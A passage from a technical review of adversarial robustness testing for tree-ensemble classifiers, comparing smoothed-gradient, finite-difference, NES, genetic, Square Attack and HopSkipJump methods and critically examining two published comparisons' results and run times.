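A search that only measures accuracy under attack can stop as soon as the original ensemble's predicted label flips, and only inputs whose label hasn't flipped need a restart. The smoothed model's label is a poor stopping signal. Carlini and colleagues advise that an attack using a substitute model should look for inputs that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, which means continuing well past the substitute's decision boundary.

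After finding an adversarial example, the search continues with a smaller perturbation budget to estimate the minimal perturbation. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) samples the starting point of each restart at half the distance from the original input to the best adversarial example so far, which concentrates the search on closer adversarial examples.

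### Masked gradients and differentiable stand-ins

Neural-network researchers met a similar problem, called gradient masking, when defences left attackers without a useful gradient. Masking makes a model look robust without removing its adversarial examples. A tree ensemble masks its gradient even when nobody intends it to. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

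For defences with a step that has no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues proposed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA computes the model's output exactly and replaces that step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. They found that using the approximation for the output as well was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. STA uses its smoothed model for both the output and the gradient.

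How much this matters for trees depends on the update. If the attack computes the score on the original model and takes only the score's gradient from the smoothed one, the loss gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{J} \approx \mathcal{J}'(f(\mathbf{x}))\, \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \tilde{f}(\mathbf{x})$$

With two classes and the logistic loss, the first factor changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so sign steps would be identical. With more classes, using the exact scores can change which wrong class the attack targets.

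Applying BPDA at each split changes more. The input follows its one real path, and the sigmoid supplies only the slope at each split on that path:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{D}}{\partial x_j} \approx \sum_{\substack{k \text{ on the path} \\ k \text{ splits on } j}} \big(\mathcal{D}_k^{\text{above}} - \mathcal{D}_k^{\text{below}}\big) \frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{\tau\sigma_j}$$

At (0.3, 0.4), with a temperature of 0.1, this gives 0.90 for $x_1$ and 0.28 for $x_2$, compared with 0.89 and 0.27 for the fully smoothed model. The code also has to find the original output on the other side of each split, so it evaluates $d(d+1)/2$ splits in total for a full tree of depth $d$. At depth 12, that is 78 splits instead of 4,095, with no sampling noise, but splits on other branches contribute nothing. Castiglione and colleagues don't test this version, so it is unclear whether it finds more failures than STA.

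The stand-in can also be trained. Nassiri and colleagues attacked XGBoost through a small neural network trained to imitate its probabilities. This works without access to the trees, but the network has to learn roughly where the thresholds are, whereas a smoothed copy contains them exactly.

### Diagnosing a failed search

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six automatic signs that a gradient attack has gone wrong. Most of them carry over to smoothed trees, where the common failures look like this:

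| Failure | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoids | The smoothed score's gradient is zero or tiny | Raise the temperature |
| Saturated loss | The score has a gradient but the loss doesn't | Attack the score directly |
| Success on the smoothed model only | The smoothed label flips and the original doesn't | Continue past the smoothed boundary, or lower the temperature |
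| Stalled search | The input stops moving or alternates between two points | Use smaller steps, noise or a restart |
| Too few steps | The loss is still rising at the end | Run more steps |
| Lost success | The original label flipped earlier but not at the last point | Save every success |
| Too few restarts | Accuracy keeps falling as restarts increase | Add restarts until it levels off |

Pintor and colleagues count a search as unfinished if the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack improves. Stopping too early can make a model look much more robust than it is. One defence appeared to keep 48% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, but Pintor and colleagues reduced this to zero with 100 steps.

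An attack can find an input that fools the model but fail to return it, which is easy to overlook because the fault is in the attack software. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had fooled the model. On one defence, this affected 23% of inputs.

A saturated loss is a separate problem from saturated splits. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading neural networks so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, and an altered loss fixed this. A boosted ensemble with a score of 20 would have the same problem under the logistic loss in 32-bit arithmetic.

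Errors in the gradient code need a separate check. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, compares the computed gradient with the change in loss between two nearby points, along 10 random directions per input. For trees, this check has to run on the smoothed model, because both quantities are almost always zero on the original. It would detect the misprinted sampling formula in the STA preprint, but not the misprinted node formula, because that error makes the smoothed model constant and zero is then the correct gradient.

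Some failures are visible only in the results of the whole test. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, including a one-step attack that outperforms a many-step one and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. With neural networks, these signs suggest that a defence is masking its gradient, but with trees they suggest that the smoothed copy or the search settings are poor.

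An attack with an unlimited budget should also succeed on every input, provided the model can give both labels. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a similar test on image defences, running 400 steps at a large budget. Only one defence withstood the attack, and the paper attributes its apparent robustness to gradient masking. STA's results on German Credit look suspicious by this test. With noise and a budget of 0.8, which lets most features take almost any value in the data, the random forest still had an accuracy of 19.97%. The search probably missed many adversarial examples, although it may have been unable to change features with many repeated values.

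A more direct test is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) did this for 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed the test for 11 of them. For each test input, the method retrains only the last layer of the neural network to give one label to the input and points near it, and the other label to random points at the edge of the budget.

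The method can be adapted to trees because an ensemble's score is also a weighted sum, in which each leaf value counts only if the input reaches that leaf. A tester can keep every split and refit the leaf values:

1. Sample points close to the input and points at the edge of its budget.
2. Record which leaves each point reaches.
3. Fit new leaf values that separate the two groups perfectly, and rescale them to the original range of scores. If no such values exist, skip the input.
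4. Smooth the modified ensemble and attack it with the same settings as before.
5. Attack it again with random points, using about the same number of queries.

If random points succeed nearly every time, the planted examples were too easy to find, and the test provides little evidence about the gradient search. If the gradient search often fails to find them, its results on the original model aren't reliable evidence of robustness. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing, because the original model's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones.

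## Random and black-box search on tree ensembles

A black-box attack runs on the original model, so the tester doesn't need a smoothed copy, a smoothing temperature or access to the trees. Any adversarial example it finds works on that model and needs no further check. But each query returns one value of a step function, and nearby queries usually return the same value. Black-box methods differ mainly in how they search despite these flat regions.

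### Uniform random draws

The simplest attack draws each feature uniformly from its allowed interval, queries the model, and repeats until the label changes or the queries run out. Flat regions don't affect it because it never compares scores.

In the two-tree example, with the input (0.3, 0.4) and a budget of 0.35, each random draw flips the label about 7% of the time, so 50 draws succeed in 97.5% of runs. The success rate is this high because only $x_1$ has to cross a threshold. If $k$ features must all cross together, and each crosses in 1/14 of its interval as $x_1$ does, the chance per draw is $(1/14)^k$. That is 0.5% for two features, 0.04% for three, and about 1 in 538,000 for five. A leaf at depth 5 can require five such crossings.

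### ZOO: finite differences

*ZOO* (2017), short for "zeroth order optimization", presents an attack on neural networks that estimates the gradient from the model's scores. It picks a feature $j$ at random and queries the model a small distance $h$ to either side:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{f(\mathbf{x} + h\mathbf{e}_j) - f(\mathbf{x} - h\mathbf{e}_j)}{2h}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_j$ changes only feature $j$, and $f$ is the loss or score under attack. The attack moves the feature according to this slope and then picks another feature. The paper's experiments used $h = 0.0001$.

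At (0.3, 0.4), the two queries for $x_1$ are at 0.3001 and 0.2999. Both return 0.8, so the estimate is exactly zero, and the same happens for $x_2$. A second version of ZOO also estimates the curvature, but that estimate is zero too.

The ZOO paper cites proofs that methods of this kind converge to a point where the gradient is zero if the function is smooth. A tree ensemble isn't smooth, so the proofs don't apply to it. Even if they did, the guarantee would be useless because a tree ensemble's gradient is zero at almost every input.

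The method can work with a larger $h$. With $h = 0.3$, the queries for $x_1$ are at 0.6 and 0, the scores are 0.8 and −1.2, and the estimated slope is 3.3. With $h = 0.29$, the estimated slope is zero again. The formula gives the exact slope of a smoothed version of $f$, which averages $f$ over the window from $x_j - h$ to $x_j + h$. Raising $h$ therefore has much the same benefits and drawbacks as raising the temperature in STA.

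The number of queries was the main concern for images. Estimating one full gradient for a large image network takes 536,406 queries, which is why ZOO updates only a few pixels at a time. For a table with 48 features, it takes 96 queries, so on tabular data the zero gradient estimates matter much more than the number of queries.

### NES: averages over Gaussian noise

Natural evolutionary strategies (NES) use random directions instead of one feature at a time. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied them to image classifiers. Their attack follows the gradient of the model's average output over Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ around the input, which it estimates from $m$ pairs of queries:

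$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{x} + \sigma\mathbf{u})] \approx \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{u}_i \big[ f(\mathbf{x} + \sigma\mathbf{u}_i) - f(\mathbf{x} - \sigma\mathbf{u}_i) \big]$$

The derivation uses the log-derivative trick, as in STA-Sampling. Moving the input changes the probability of each noisy point but not the model's output there, so $f$ doesn't have to be differentiable. PGD then steps using the sign of the estimated gradient.

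Ilyas and colleagues used a width of 0.001 and 50 samples per step, for pixels between 0 and 1. In the two-tree example, the $x_1$ threshold is 300 of these widths away, so every query returns 0.8 and the estimate is zero. With a width of 0.1, the threshold is three widths away and a draw crosses it about 0.13% of the time. With 25 pairs, about 93% of steps have no crossing and give an estimate of exactly zero. In most of the others, the estimate for $x_1$ is around 1.3, although the exact value is 0.09. A width of 0.3 works much better because about 16% of draws cross the threshold. The exact gradient is then 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$, which correctly ranks $x_1$ first.

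Pairing the samples matters in flat regions. Without it, each sample multiplies a random direction by the constant score of 0.8. With 50 samples and a width of 0.1, the estimate for $x_1$ then has a standard deviation of about 1.1, roughly 13 times the gradient, and the attack would move at random. Subtracting the score at one query from the score at its mirror image removes the constant, as a baseline does in STA-Sampling.

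#### How NES smoothing differs from sigmoid splits

NES and STA both follow the gradient of a smoothed model, but they smooth it differently. NES adds one random number to each feature, so every split on that feature tests the same noisy value. A sigmoid split can also be interpreted as adding noise, because its weight is the probability that the feature exceeds the threshold after adding noise from a logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. But Castiglione and colleagues multiply these weights along each path, which amounts to drawing new noise at every node.

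If a path tests each feature only once, the two calculations agree for noise of the same shape and width. They disagree when a path tests a feature twice. Take a tree with thresholds at 0 and 1 on a single feature, an input of 0.5, and logistic noise of scale 1. For the leaf that covers 0 to 1, shared noise gives a weight of

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.5) - \mathrm{sigmoid}(-0.5) \approx 0.24$$

and independent noise gives

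$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.5) \times \mathrm{sigmoid}(0.5) \approx 0.39$$

The other leaves also differ, and with independent noise they depend on which threshold is at the root:

| Leaf | Shared noise | Independent noise, root tests 0 | Independent noise, root tests 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.245 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Above 1 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 0.378 |

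The two layouts make identical predictions for every input, but sigmoid splits turn them into different smoothed models. If the leaves hold −1, 0 and +1 from lowest to highest, shared noise gives both layouts a score of 0. Independent noise gives a score of −0.14 for one and +0.14 for the other, so the smoothed label depends on the layout.

The difference is small when the noise is narrow compared with the leaf. At a noise scale of 0.1, both methods give the middle leaf a weight of 0.987. The difference should matter most for deep trees that split the same feature into narrow intervals, and less for the depth-4 forests on which Castiglione and colleagues tested STA.

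The settings of the two methods aren't interchangeable either. A temperature of 0.1 smooths more than an NES width of 0.1, because logistic noise of scale 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.18. At (0.3, 0.4), smoothing with this temperature gives the far side of the $x_1$ threshold a weight of 4.7%, while NES gives it 0.13%.

Smoothing by noise can work even when the model returns only labels. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a measure of how often noisy copies of an input receive the target label. In the two-tree example, with uniform noise of up to 0.35 per feature, 7% of copies of (0.3, 0.4) are classified as negative, as are 21% of copies of (0.2, 0.4). The share rises as $x_1$ falls, so the attack should lower $x_1$, even though both inputs have the same label and score. Attacks with labels alone need many more queries. On a large image classifier, the median was 2.7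 million queries, compared with 11,550 when the attack could read the probabilities.

### GenAttack: a genetic search

The genetic search in *GenAttack* (2018) estimates no gradient. It keeps a small population of changed inputs, six in the paper's experiments on small images, and tries to improve them:

1. Draw the population uniformly from the allowed region.
2. Query the model on each member and compute its fitness. With two classes, this is the log-odds of the incorrect label.
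3. Stop if the fittest member has the incorrect label. Otherwise, carry it into the next generation unchanged.
4. Fill the other places with children. Choose two parents for each child, favouring fitter ones, and take each feature from one parent or the other.
5. Add random noise to a few of each child's features, return any that have left the budget to its limit, and go back to step 2.

In the two-tree example with a budget of 0.35, at least one of the first six draws has a negative score in 36% of runs. In the other 64%, all six have a score of 0.8, so choosing parents by fitness is the same as choosing them at random, and success depends on the noise in step 5.

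Larger ensembles usually give such a search more score changes to follow, because hundreds of trees have thousands of thresholds, and crossing one often changes the score slightly without changing the label. In the earlier example, five features must cross together. If the model has only those five features and each crossing lowers the correct class's score a little, a search that redraws one feature at a time and keeps every improvement needs about 160 queries on average, compared with 538,000 random draws. GenAttack can also combine a member that has crossed one threshold with a member that has crossed another.

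But the score may not change until all five features have crossed their thresholds, for instance if a single leaf produces the other label. In that case, the intermediate scores can't guide the search, so it does no better than random drawing.

The printed formula for mixing parents needs care. It takes a feature from the first parent with probability

$$p = \frac{\text{fitness}_1}{\text{fitness}_1 + \text{fitness}_2}$$

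With two classes, the log-odds are negative until the attack succeeds. If the parents' values are −1 and −3, the formula gives the fitter parent only a 25% share. A tester can avoid this by using the positive selection probabilities from step 4 instead.

### Square Attack: random search that keeps improvements

Square Attack follows a single input. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, distinguish this kind of random search from repeated independent draws, because each new attempt builds on the best input so far. For budgets that limit the largest change to any feature, it works as follows:

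1. Move every feature to one end of its allowed interval, choosing the end at random.
2. Pick a block of features and an end for them at random, and move the block there.
3. Query the model. Keep the move if it reduces the correct class's lead over the strongest other class, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller blocks as the search continues, and stop when the label changes.

In images, the block is a square of neighbouring pixels, which suits how image networks process their inputs. Columns in a table can be in any order, so a random subset of features is a more natural choice.

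In the two-tree example, searching only the ends of each feature's range helps a great deal, because half of the possible starting points have $x_1 = -0.05$ and already give a negative score, compared with 7% of uniform draws. In the five-feature case, a random choice of ends crosses all five thresholds once in 32 attempts on average. If each crossing also lowers the score, moving one feature at a time takes about 23 queries on average, even when no feature has crossed its threshold at the start.

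Trying only the ends of the allowed interval can also miss adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the ends because successful attacks on images usually change almost every pixel by the full budget, but a tree's output can change at one threshold and change back at a second. Suppose a model gives the negative label only when $x_1$ is between −0.02 and 0. Neither end of the interval, −0.05 or 0.65, is in this band, but a uniform draw lands in it 2.9% of the time. Repeating the attack with a budget of 0.31 would find the band because the lower end is then −0.01, so testers should keep any success from a smaller budget when they report results for a larger one.

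Step 3 requires a strict improvement, so the search undoes any move that leaves the score unchanged. Accepting ties would let the input drift across a flat region until it came within one move of a useful threshold. The code change is small, but Andriushchenko and colleagues don't test it on trees, and their convergence result assumes a smooth function.

### HopSkipJump: labels only

HopSkipJump works backwards from an input that already has the other label:

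1. Find any input with the other label.
2. Search by repeated halving along the line from there to the original input, until the point is just on the other label's side of the boundary.
3. Query random points around it and average the directions that lead to the other label. This estimates which way the boundary faces.
4. Take a step in that direction, and return to step 2.

The shape of a tree ensemble's decision boundary hinders the attack because the boundary consists of straight sides that meet at corners. Flat scores don't hinder it, because the attack doesn't use scores, and random points close to the boundary still receive different labels.

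In the two-tree example, suppose the search starts at (0.3, −0.6), where the label is negative. A binary search along the line from there to the original input at (0.3, 0.4) leads to the decision boundary at (0.3, 0), which is 0.4 from the input. If the random points stay close to the boundary, they show that the negative side is straight down. A step down followed by another binary search leads back to (0.3, 0).

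The nearest adversarial example is (0, 0.4), at a distance of 0.3. To reach it along the boundary, the search would have to pass the corner at (0, 0), where the Euclidean distance rises to 0.5. An attack that accepts only moves that shorten the distance therefore stops at a distance of 0.4. A search started from (−0.7, 0.4) would go straight to the nearest example, so trying several starting points is worthwhile.

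Zhang and colleagues describe the same trap with an ensemble of three trees, and their measurements suggest that it matters in practice. On a boosted model for handwritten digits with 200 trees per class, HopSkipJump's largest change to any pixel was on average 8.36 times that of an exact solver. They report that HopSkipJump uses 100 to 632 queries per iteration. SignOPT, another label-only attack, did worse than HopSkipJump on this model, while Cube, a random search designed for tree ensembles, did better.

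### A comparison on security data

In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey compared ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on random forests and XGBoost models. They used four security datasets: one of phishing addresses and three of network traffic. Their Robustness Index averages the accuracy under attack over all budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

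They approximate the integral from ten budgets, including zero. If an attack never succeeds, the index equals the model's ordinary accuracy. Even if it always succeeds at the nine non-zero budgets, the index is about 0.05 because the accuracy at zero still counts. Lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Data and model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
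| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

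(The paper's discussion gives ZOO's result on the UNSW-NB15 forest as 0.949 and describes all four XGBoost results as 0.97 to 0.99. These claims conflict with its results table. The forest's baseline in a separate retraining experiment, 0.809, supports the table, whose figures appear here.)

Square Attack was the strongest of the three attacks on all eight models. A tester who used only ZOO would judge the phishing XGBoost model almost perfectly robust and prefer it to the random forest, but the random forest was more robust under Square Attack.

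#### Why ZOO failed

Rajhans and Khawarey attribute ZOO's failure to XGBoost's flat regions. To check whether ZOO needed more queries, they varied the share of features it tested from 12% to 100%, and the index for the phishing XGBoost model stayed at 0.970. In a second test, on only 50 inputs, they raised the number of steps from 20 to 200. The index stayed at 0.920, which would correspond to 46 correct predictions at every budget. More queries helped a little against the phishing forest, where the index fell from 0.957 to 0.926 in the first test and from 0.843 to 0.820 in the second. On UNSW-NB15, testing more features also lowered XGBoost's index, from 0.964 to 0.852.

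Their conclusion that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's step-shaped output is too strong, because neither test varied the distance $h$ between queries. The paper doesn't report the value of $h$ either. In the two-tree example, more queries at $h = 0.0001$ would never help, while a single pair at $h = 0.3$ is enough. The experiments show that adding queries doesn't fix ZOO on the phishing data, but a larger $h$ might.

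The paper attributes ZOO's better results on forests to averaging, which it says makes their boundaries smoother. Averaging does make each step in the score smaller, but the score is still constant between thresholds. The forests could also have far more thresholds. On the phishing data, the forest's 200 trees of depth 12 can have up to 819,000 splits, compared with 12,600 for XGBoost's 200 trees of depth 6. A query at a fixed distance is therefore more likely to cross a threshold in the forest, which may explain part of the difference.

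ZOO did the most damage to the forest trained on HIKARI-2021, which has 83 features, the most of the four datasets. This counts against Rajhans and Khawarey's suggestion that ZOO does better against forests when the data has fewer features. A similar claim about HopSkipJump is only partly convincing. On XGBoost, HopSkipJump's index exceeded Square Attack's by 0.06 with 10 features, 0.51 with 43, 0.29 with 48 and 0.46 with 83. The gap was smallest with the fewest features, but the rest follow no clear order, and on the forest trained on the 48-feature phishing data it was only 0.01.

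#### How far the comparison can be trusted

At each budget, Square Attack used 150 queries per input, while ZOO used 20 per feature plus another 20, or 980 on the phishing data. Since ZOO had more queries, the difference can't explain its poor results.

A small query budget may explain some of HopSkipJump's weaker performance against Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarey allowed it eight iterations with 20 random directions each, far fewer queries than Zhang and colleagues list for each iteration. Twenty directions can't cover a space of 48 features, so the direction estimates were probably poor. With more queries, HopSkipJump might come closer to Square Attack or overtake it.

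Each result comes from only 300 test inputs, or 120 for HopSkipJump. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3 points with 300 inputs and 5 points with 120, so the 0.01 difference on the phishing forest is within sampling error. The large gaps are more reliable. Over five random seeds, which also changed the training data and the model, ZOO's index for XGBoost exceeded Square Attack's by an average of 0.534 to 0.575, depending on the dataset, with standard deviations of at most 0.035. The single-run gap of 0.618 on the phishing data, the largest in the table, is somewhat above the five-seed average of 0.575.

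A more serious problem is that none of the attacks checked whether a changed input could exist. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the 48 phishing features as having two or three possible values. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest budget can change it by at most 0.15. A feature with values of −1, 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.3. If the description is right, these changes are too small to turn one valid value into another, so every success on the phishing data used an impossible input. Rajhans and Khawarey also mention phishing features with a wide range of values, so the description may not fit all 48. Still, the index of 0.362 probably reflects how XGBoost handles fractional values more than what a phishing site could achieve.

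ZOO could use the same impossible values and still found few failures, so they don't explain its weaker result. But Square Attack's result measures risk only if the search includes the validity rules.

Rajhans and Khawarey recommend Square Attack as the main test for tree ensembles and suggest reporting the strongest available attack's result. Combining the attacks' successes is safer, as it is with runs at different temperatures, because Square Attack can miss a narrow band that uniform draws would find, and HopSkipJump can reach the boundary when the scores don't help guide the search.

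## How the smoothed attack compares with random, NES and GenAttack

The comparison on security data included no white-box attack. The only published test of STA appears to be in the 2022 preprint, where Castiglione and colleagues compared both versions of STA with random perturbation, NES and GenAttack.

The comparison used three datasets from the public UCI repository. German Credit labels loan applicants as good or bad risks, Adult records whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year, and Breast Cancer separates benign from malignant tumours. For each dataset, the researchers trained XGBoost models and random forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4, leaving the other settings at their defaults. They used three-fold cross-validation, training on two-thirds of the data and attacking the remaining third in each fold, and averaged the results over the folds. The percentile budgets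 were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

### Accuracy under attack

These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.2, in percent:

| Data and model | No attack | Random | NES | GenAttack | STA-Exhaustive | STA-Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, random forest | 71.89 | 70.54 | 45.60 | 42.90 | 44.80 | 45.60 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 75.29 | 72.91 | 41.49 | 25.39 | 42.29 | 42.29 |
| Adult, random forest | 77.59 | 43.71 | 7.24 | 7.63 | 7.07 | 7.11 |
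| Adult, XGBoost | 85.28 | 44.66 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Breast Cancer, random forest | 95.43 | 89.91 | 10.55 | 8.09 | 7.38 | 8.97 |
| Breast Cancer, XGBoost | 95.95 | 84.53 | 9.14 | 7.38 | 7.56 | 7.73 |

#### Random perturbation

Random perturbation did far worse than the other four attacks in every row. On the Adult forest it left accuracy at 43.71%, while the others all brought it below 8%.

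Castiglione and colleagues don't say how many random draws each input received. If it was one, that draw succeeded on 44% of the inputs that the Adult forest had classified correctly. If every draw had the same 44% chance of success on every input, five draws would cut accuracy to about 4.4%, below STA-Exhaustive's 7.07%. Real inputs vary in difficulty, so reaching that level would take more than five draws, possibly far more. Random search with 1,000 draws is a much stronger baseline than with one, so without the count a reader can't tell how strong a baseline STA beat.

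On German Credit, random perturbation lowered the forest's accuracy by less than 1.5 points. About 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks, so the forest's 71.89% accuracy is little better than that of a model that approves everyone. The drop may be small because the forest labels nearly everyone a good risk, so most random changes to a good applicant don't change the label.

#### NES

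STA-Exhaustive reduced accuracy more than NES in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and budget, less in 1 and equally in 4. The gaps were small, at most 4.5 points. Castiglione and colleagues describe STA as significantly better than NES in several cases and give XGBoost on Adult as an example. At a budget of 0.2, the difference there is 0.22 points, or about two people in every thousand, which is larger than the spread across folds but too small to change anyone's view of the model.

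NES uses only the model's scores, while STA uses every threshold and leaf value. Full access to the trees added very little accuracy in this experiment. NES may even have been at a disadvantage. The preprint doesn't report the noise width or number of queries for NES, and a single width can't suit both age in years and capital gains in dollars unless the features are rescaled first.

#### GenAttack

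GenAttack did better than STA-Exhaustive in 10 of the 18 combinations and worse in 4, with 3 ties. The remaining cell is misprinted as "0 ± 0.17 ± 0.25" and could be a win for GenAttack or another tie. Most of the differences are small. The exception is XGBoost on German Credit, where STA left accuracy at 42.29% and GenAttack at 25.39%. GenAttack succeeded on 66% of the correctly classified applicants and STA on 44%. GenAttack's lead was smaller at the wider budgets, 3.9 points at 0.5 and 5.9 points at 0.8.

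Castiglione and colleagues call STA competitive with GenAttack and NES. This is fair for the Adult and Breast Cancer datasets, but on German Credit, testing with STA alone would overestimate the model's accuracy under attack by at least 17 points. They warn that STA isn't guaranteed to find every weakness, and that wrongly declaring a model robust could do harm.

It isn't clear why STA missed so many failures here. NES did about as badly, at 41.49%, and both attacks follow a gradient, so the problem is probably more in the gradient search than in the smoothing. German Credit has many categorical features, and a gradient search tends not to change yes-or-no columns, whereas GenAttack changes features at random. But the forest used the same features, and GenAttack led by only 1.9 points there. GenAttack also ran for far longer, as the run times below show.

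The preprint reports the model's accuracy under each attack separately, so we don't know whether STA and GenAttack failed on the same applicants. If GenAttack succeeded on every applicant that STA did, running both would leave accuracy at 25.39%. If their successes overlapped as little as possible, at least one attack would succeed on every correctly classified applicant, and accuracy would be zero. Reporting the combined accuracy would have required no further attack runs.

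#### One path or every path

STA-Sampling lost very little accuracy compared with STA-Exhaustive. The exhaustive version did better in 9 combinations, the sampled version in 3, and they tied in 6. The largest gap was 1.59 points, on the Breast Cancer forest.

Castiglione and colleagues say the differences aren't statistically significant because the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The ranges they report are standard deviations across three folds, not confidence intervals, and in one row they don't overlap (0.76 ± 0.02 and 0.87 ± 0.03, for XGBoost on Adult). That gap is too small to matter, so their practical conclusion holds for these models, though it may not hold for deeper trees.

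#### Noise in the main results

In 12 of the 18 combinations, the main results for STA-Exhaustive are closer to the noise-free column of the preprint's separate noise test than to the noisy column. They are closer to the noisy column in 3 combinations and equally close to both in the other 3.

Some columns in the two tables may be mislabeled. The noise test is supposed to use only STA-Exhaustive, but for XGBoost on Breast Cancer at a budget of 0.2, its result without noise (7.73 ± 2.18) is the same as STA-Sampling's in the main table, and its result with noise (7.56 ± 2.23) is the same as STA-Exhaustive's. For XGBoost on Adult, the averages without noise match STA-Sampling's at all three budgets.

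If the main results did leave out the noise, they understate how well STA can perform. For XGBoost on German Credit, the noisy version reached 36.28%, better than NES but still 11 points behind GenAttack. At a budget of 0.5, it nearly matched GenAttack, with 14.49% against 14.29%. The noise narrows the gap, but GenAttack still leads in all six German Credit combinations, whichever column is right.

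### Run times

Speed is the main advantage that Castiglione and colleagues claim for STA. They ran the attacks on a cluster with Nvidia Titan V graphics processors. At a budget of 0.2, the times in seconds were:

| Data and model | STA-Exhaustive | STA-Sampling | NES | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, random forest | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 138.58 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.49 | 89.68 |
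| Adult, random forest | 3.21 | 0.37 | 4.17 | 1,084.15 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 2.86 | 0.39 | 4.41 | 180.72 |
| Breast Cancer, random forest | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.30 | 22.81 |
| Breast Cancer, XGBoost | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.66 | 18.94 |

The text of the preprint makes three claims about these times, and its own chart supports none of them in full:

| Claim | Range over all 18 combinations |
|---|---|
| STA-Exhaustive is more than 10 times faster than NES | 1.1 to 5.1 times faster |
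| STA-Exhaustive is over 100 times faster than GenAttack | 4 to 433 times faster, and over 100 in 6 combinations |
| STA-Sampling is 2 to 8 times faster than STA-Exhaustive | 7 to 8.7 times faster on Adult, no difference on the other two datasets |

STA-Sampling was about 11 times faster than NES on Adult, the only comparison with NES where the speedup was more than tenfold. STA-Exhaustive was only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than NES on the same data.

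Sampling probably made no difference on the two small datasets because fixed overhead, such as starting the computation on the graphics processor, took up most of the 0.3 seconds. Adult has tens of thousands of records, enough for the calculation itself to affect the running time. Sampling was 8.7 times faster on the Adult forest, more than twice the 3.75 times expected from efficient code at depth 4. The exhaustive version may have multiplied the weights along each path separately, in which case better code would remove much of sampling's advantage.

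GenAttack was much slower than STA-Exhaustive, particularly at the smallest budget. On the Adult forest, its time fell from 1,084 seconds at a budget of 0.2 to 121 seconds at 0.8, because it stops when it succeeds and wider budgets make success easier. STA-Exhaustive took 3.21 seconds at all three budgets. Castiglione and colleagues count this as a strength, but it also suggests that their code runs a fixed number of steps and continues after the label has changed. They call GenAttack "exponentially more expensive", but their chart only uses a logarithmic scale, and they didn't measure how GenAttack's time grows with the size of the model or the data.

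#### What the times leave out

The preprint doesn't specify whether each running time covers one input, a batch or a whole fold. The times are very unlikely to be per input, because at 1,084 seconds per input, GenAttack would have taken about four months for 10,000 people.

The attacks also may not have all used the same hardware. STA runs on the smoothed model, which suits a graphics processor. NES and GenAttack query the original model, and standard tree libraries often run on an ordinary processor. The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* measures an attack's efficiency by model queries, time and memory. Query counts for NES and GenAttack would have let readers separate the efficiency of the method from the speed of the machine.

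The times also exclude the search for a temperature. Running all four temperatures in the preprint's grid on every input would take 12.8 seconds on the Adult forest with STA-Exhaustive, three times as long as one run of NES. Trying them on a few hundred inputs first would take much less time. NES and GenAttack also have settings, but the preprint doesn't report whether anyone tuned them. If only STA was tuned, and on the same inputs that appear in the results, the accuracy comparison favours it.

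The biggest problem with the comparison is that the attacks ran for very different lengths of time. For XGBoost on German Credit, GenAttack beat STA by 17 points but ran 272 times as long. In that time, STA could have made about 270 attempts from random starting points, which might have closed the gap or might have kept getting stuck at the same points. A fairer test would plot accuracy under attack against running time for each method. This would show which attack is best for a one-minute check and which is best for an overnight run, which may well be different attacks.

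### Weaknesses in the design

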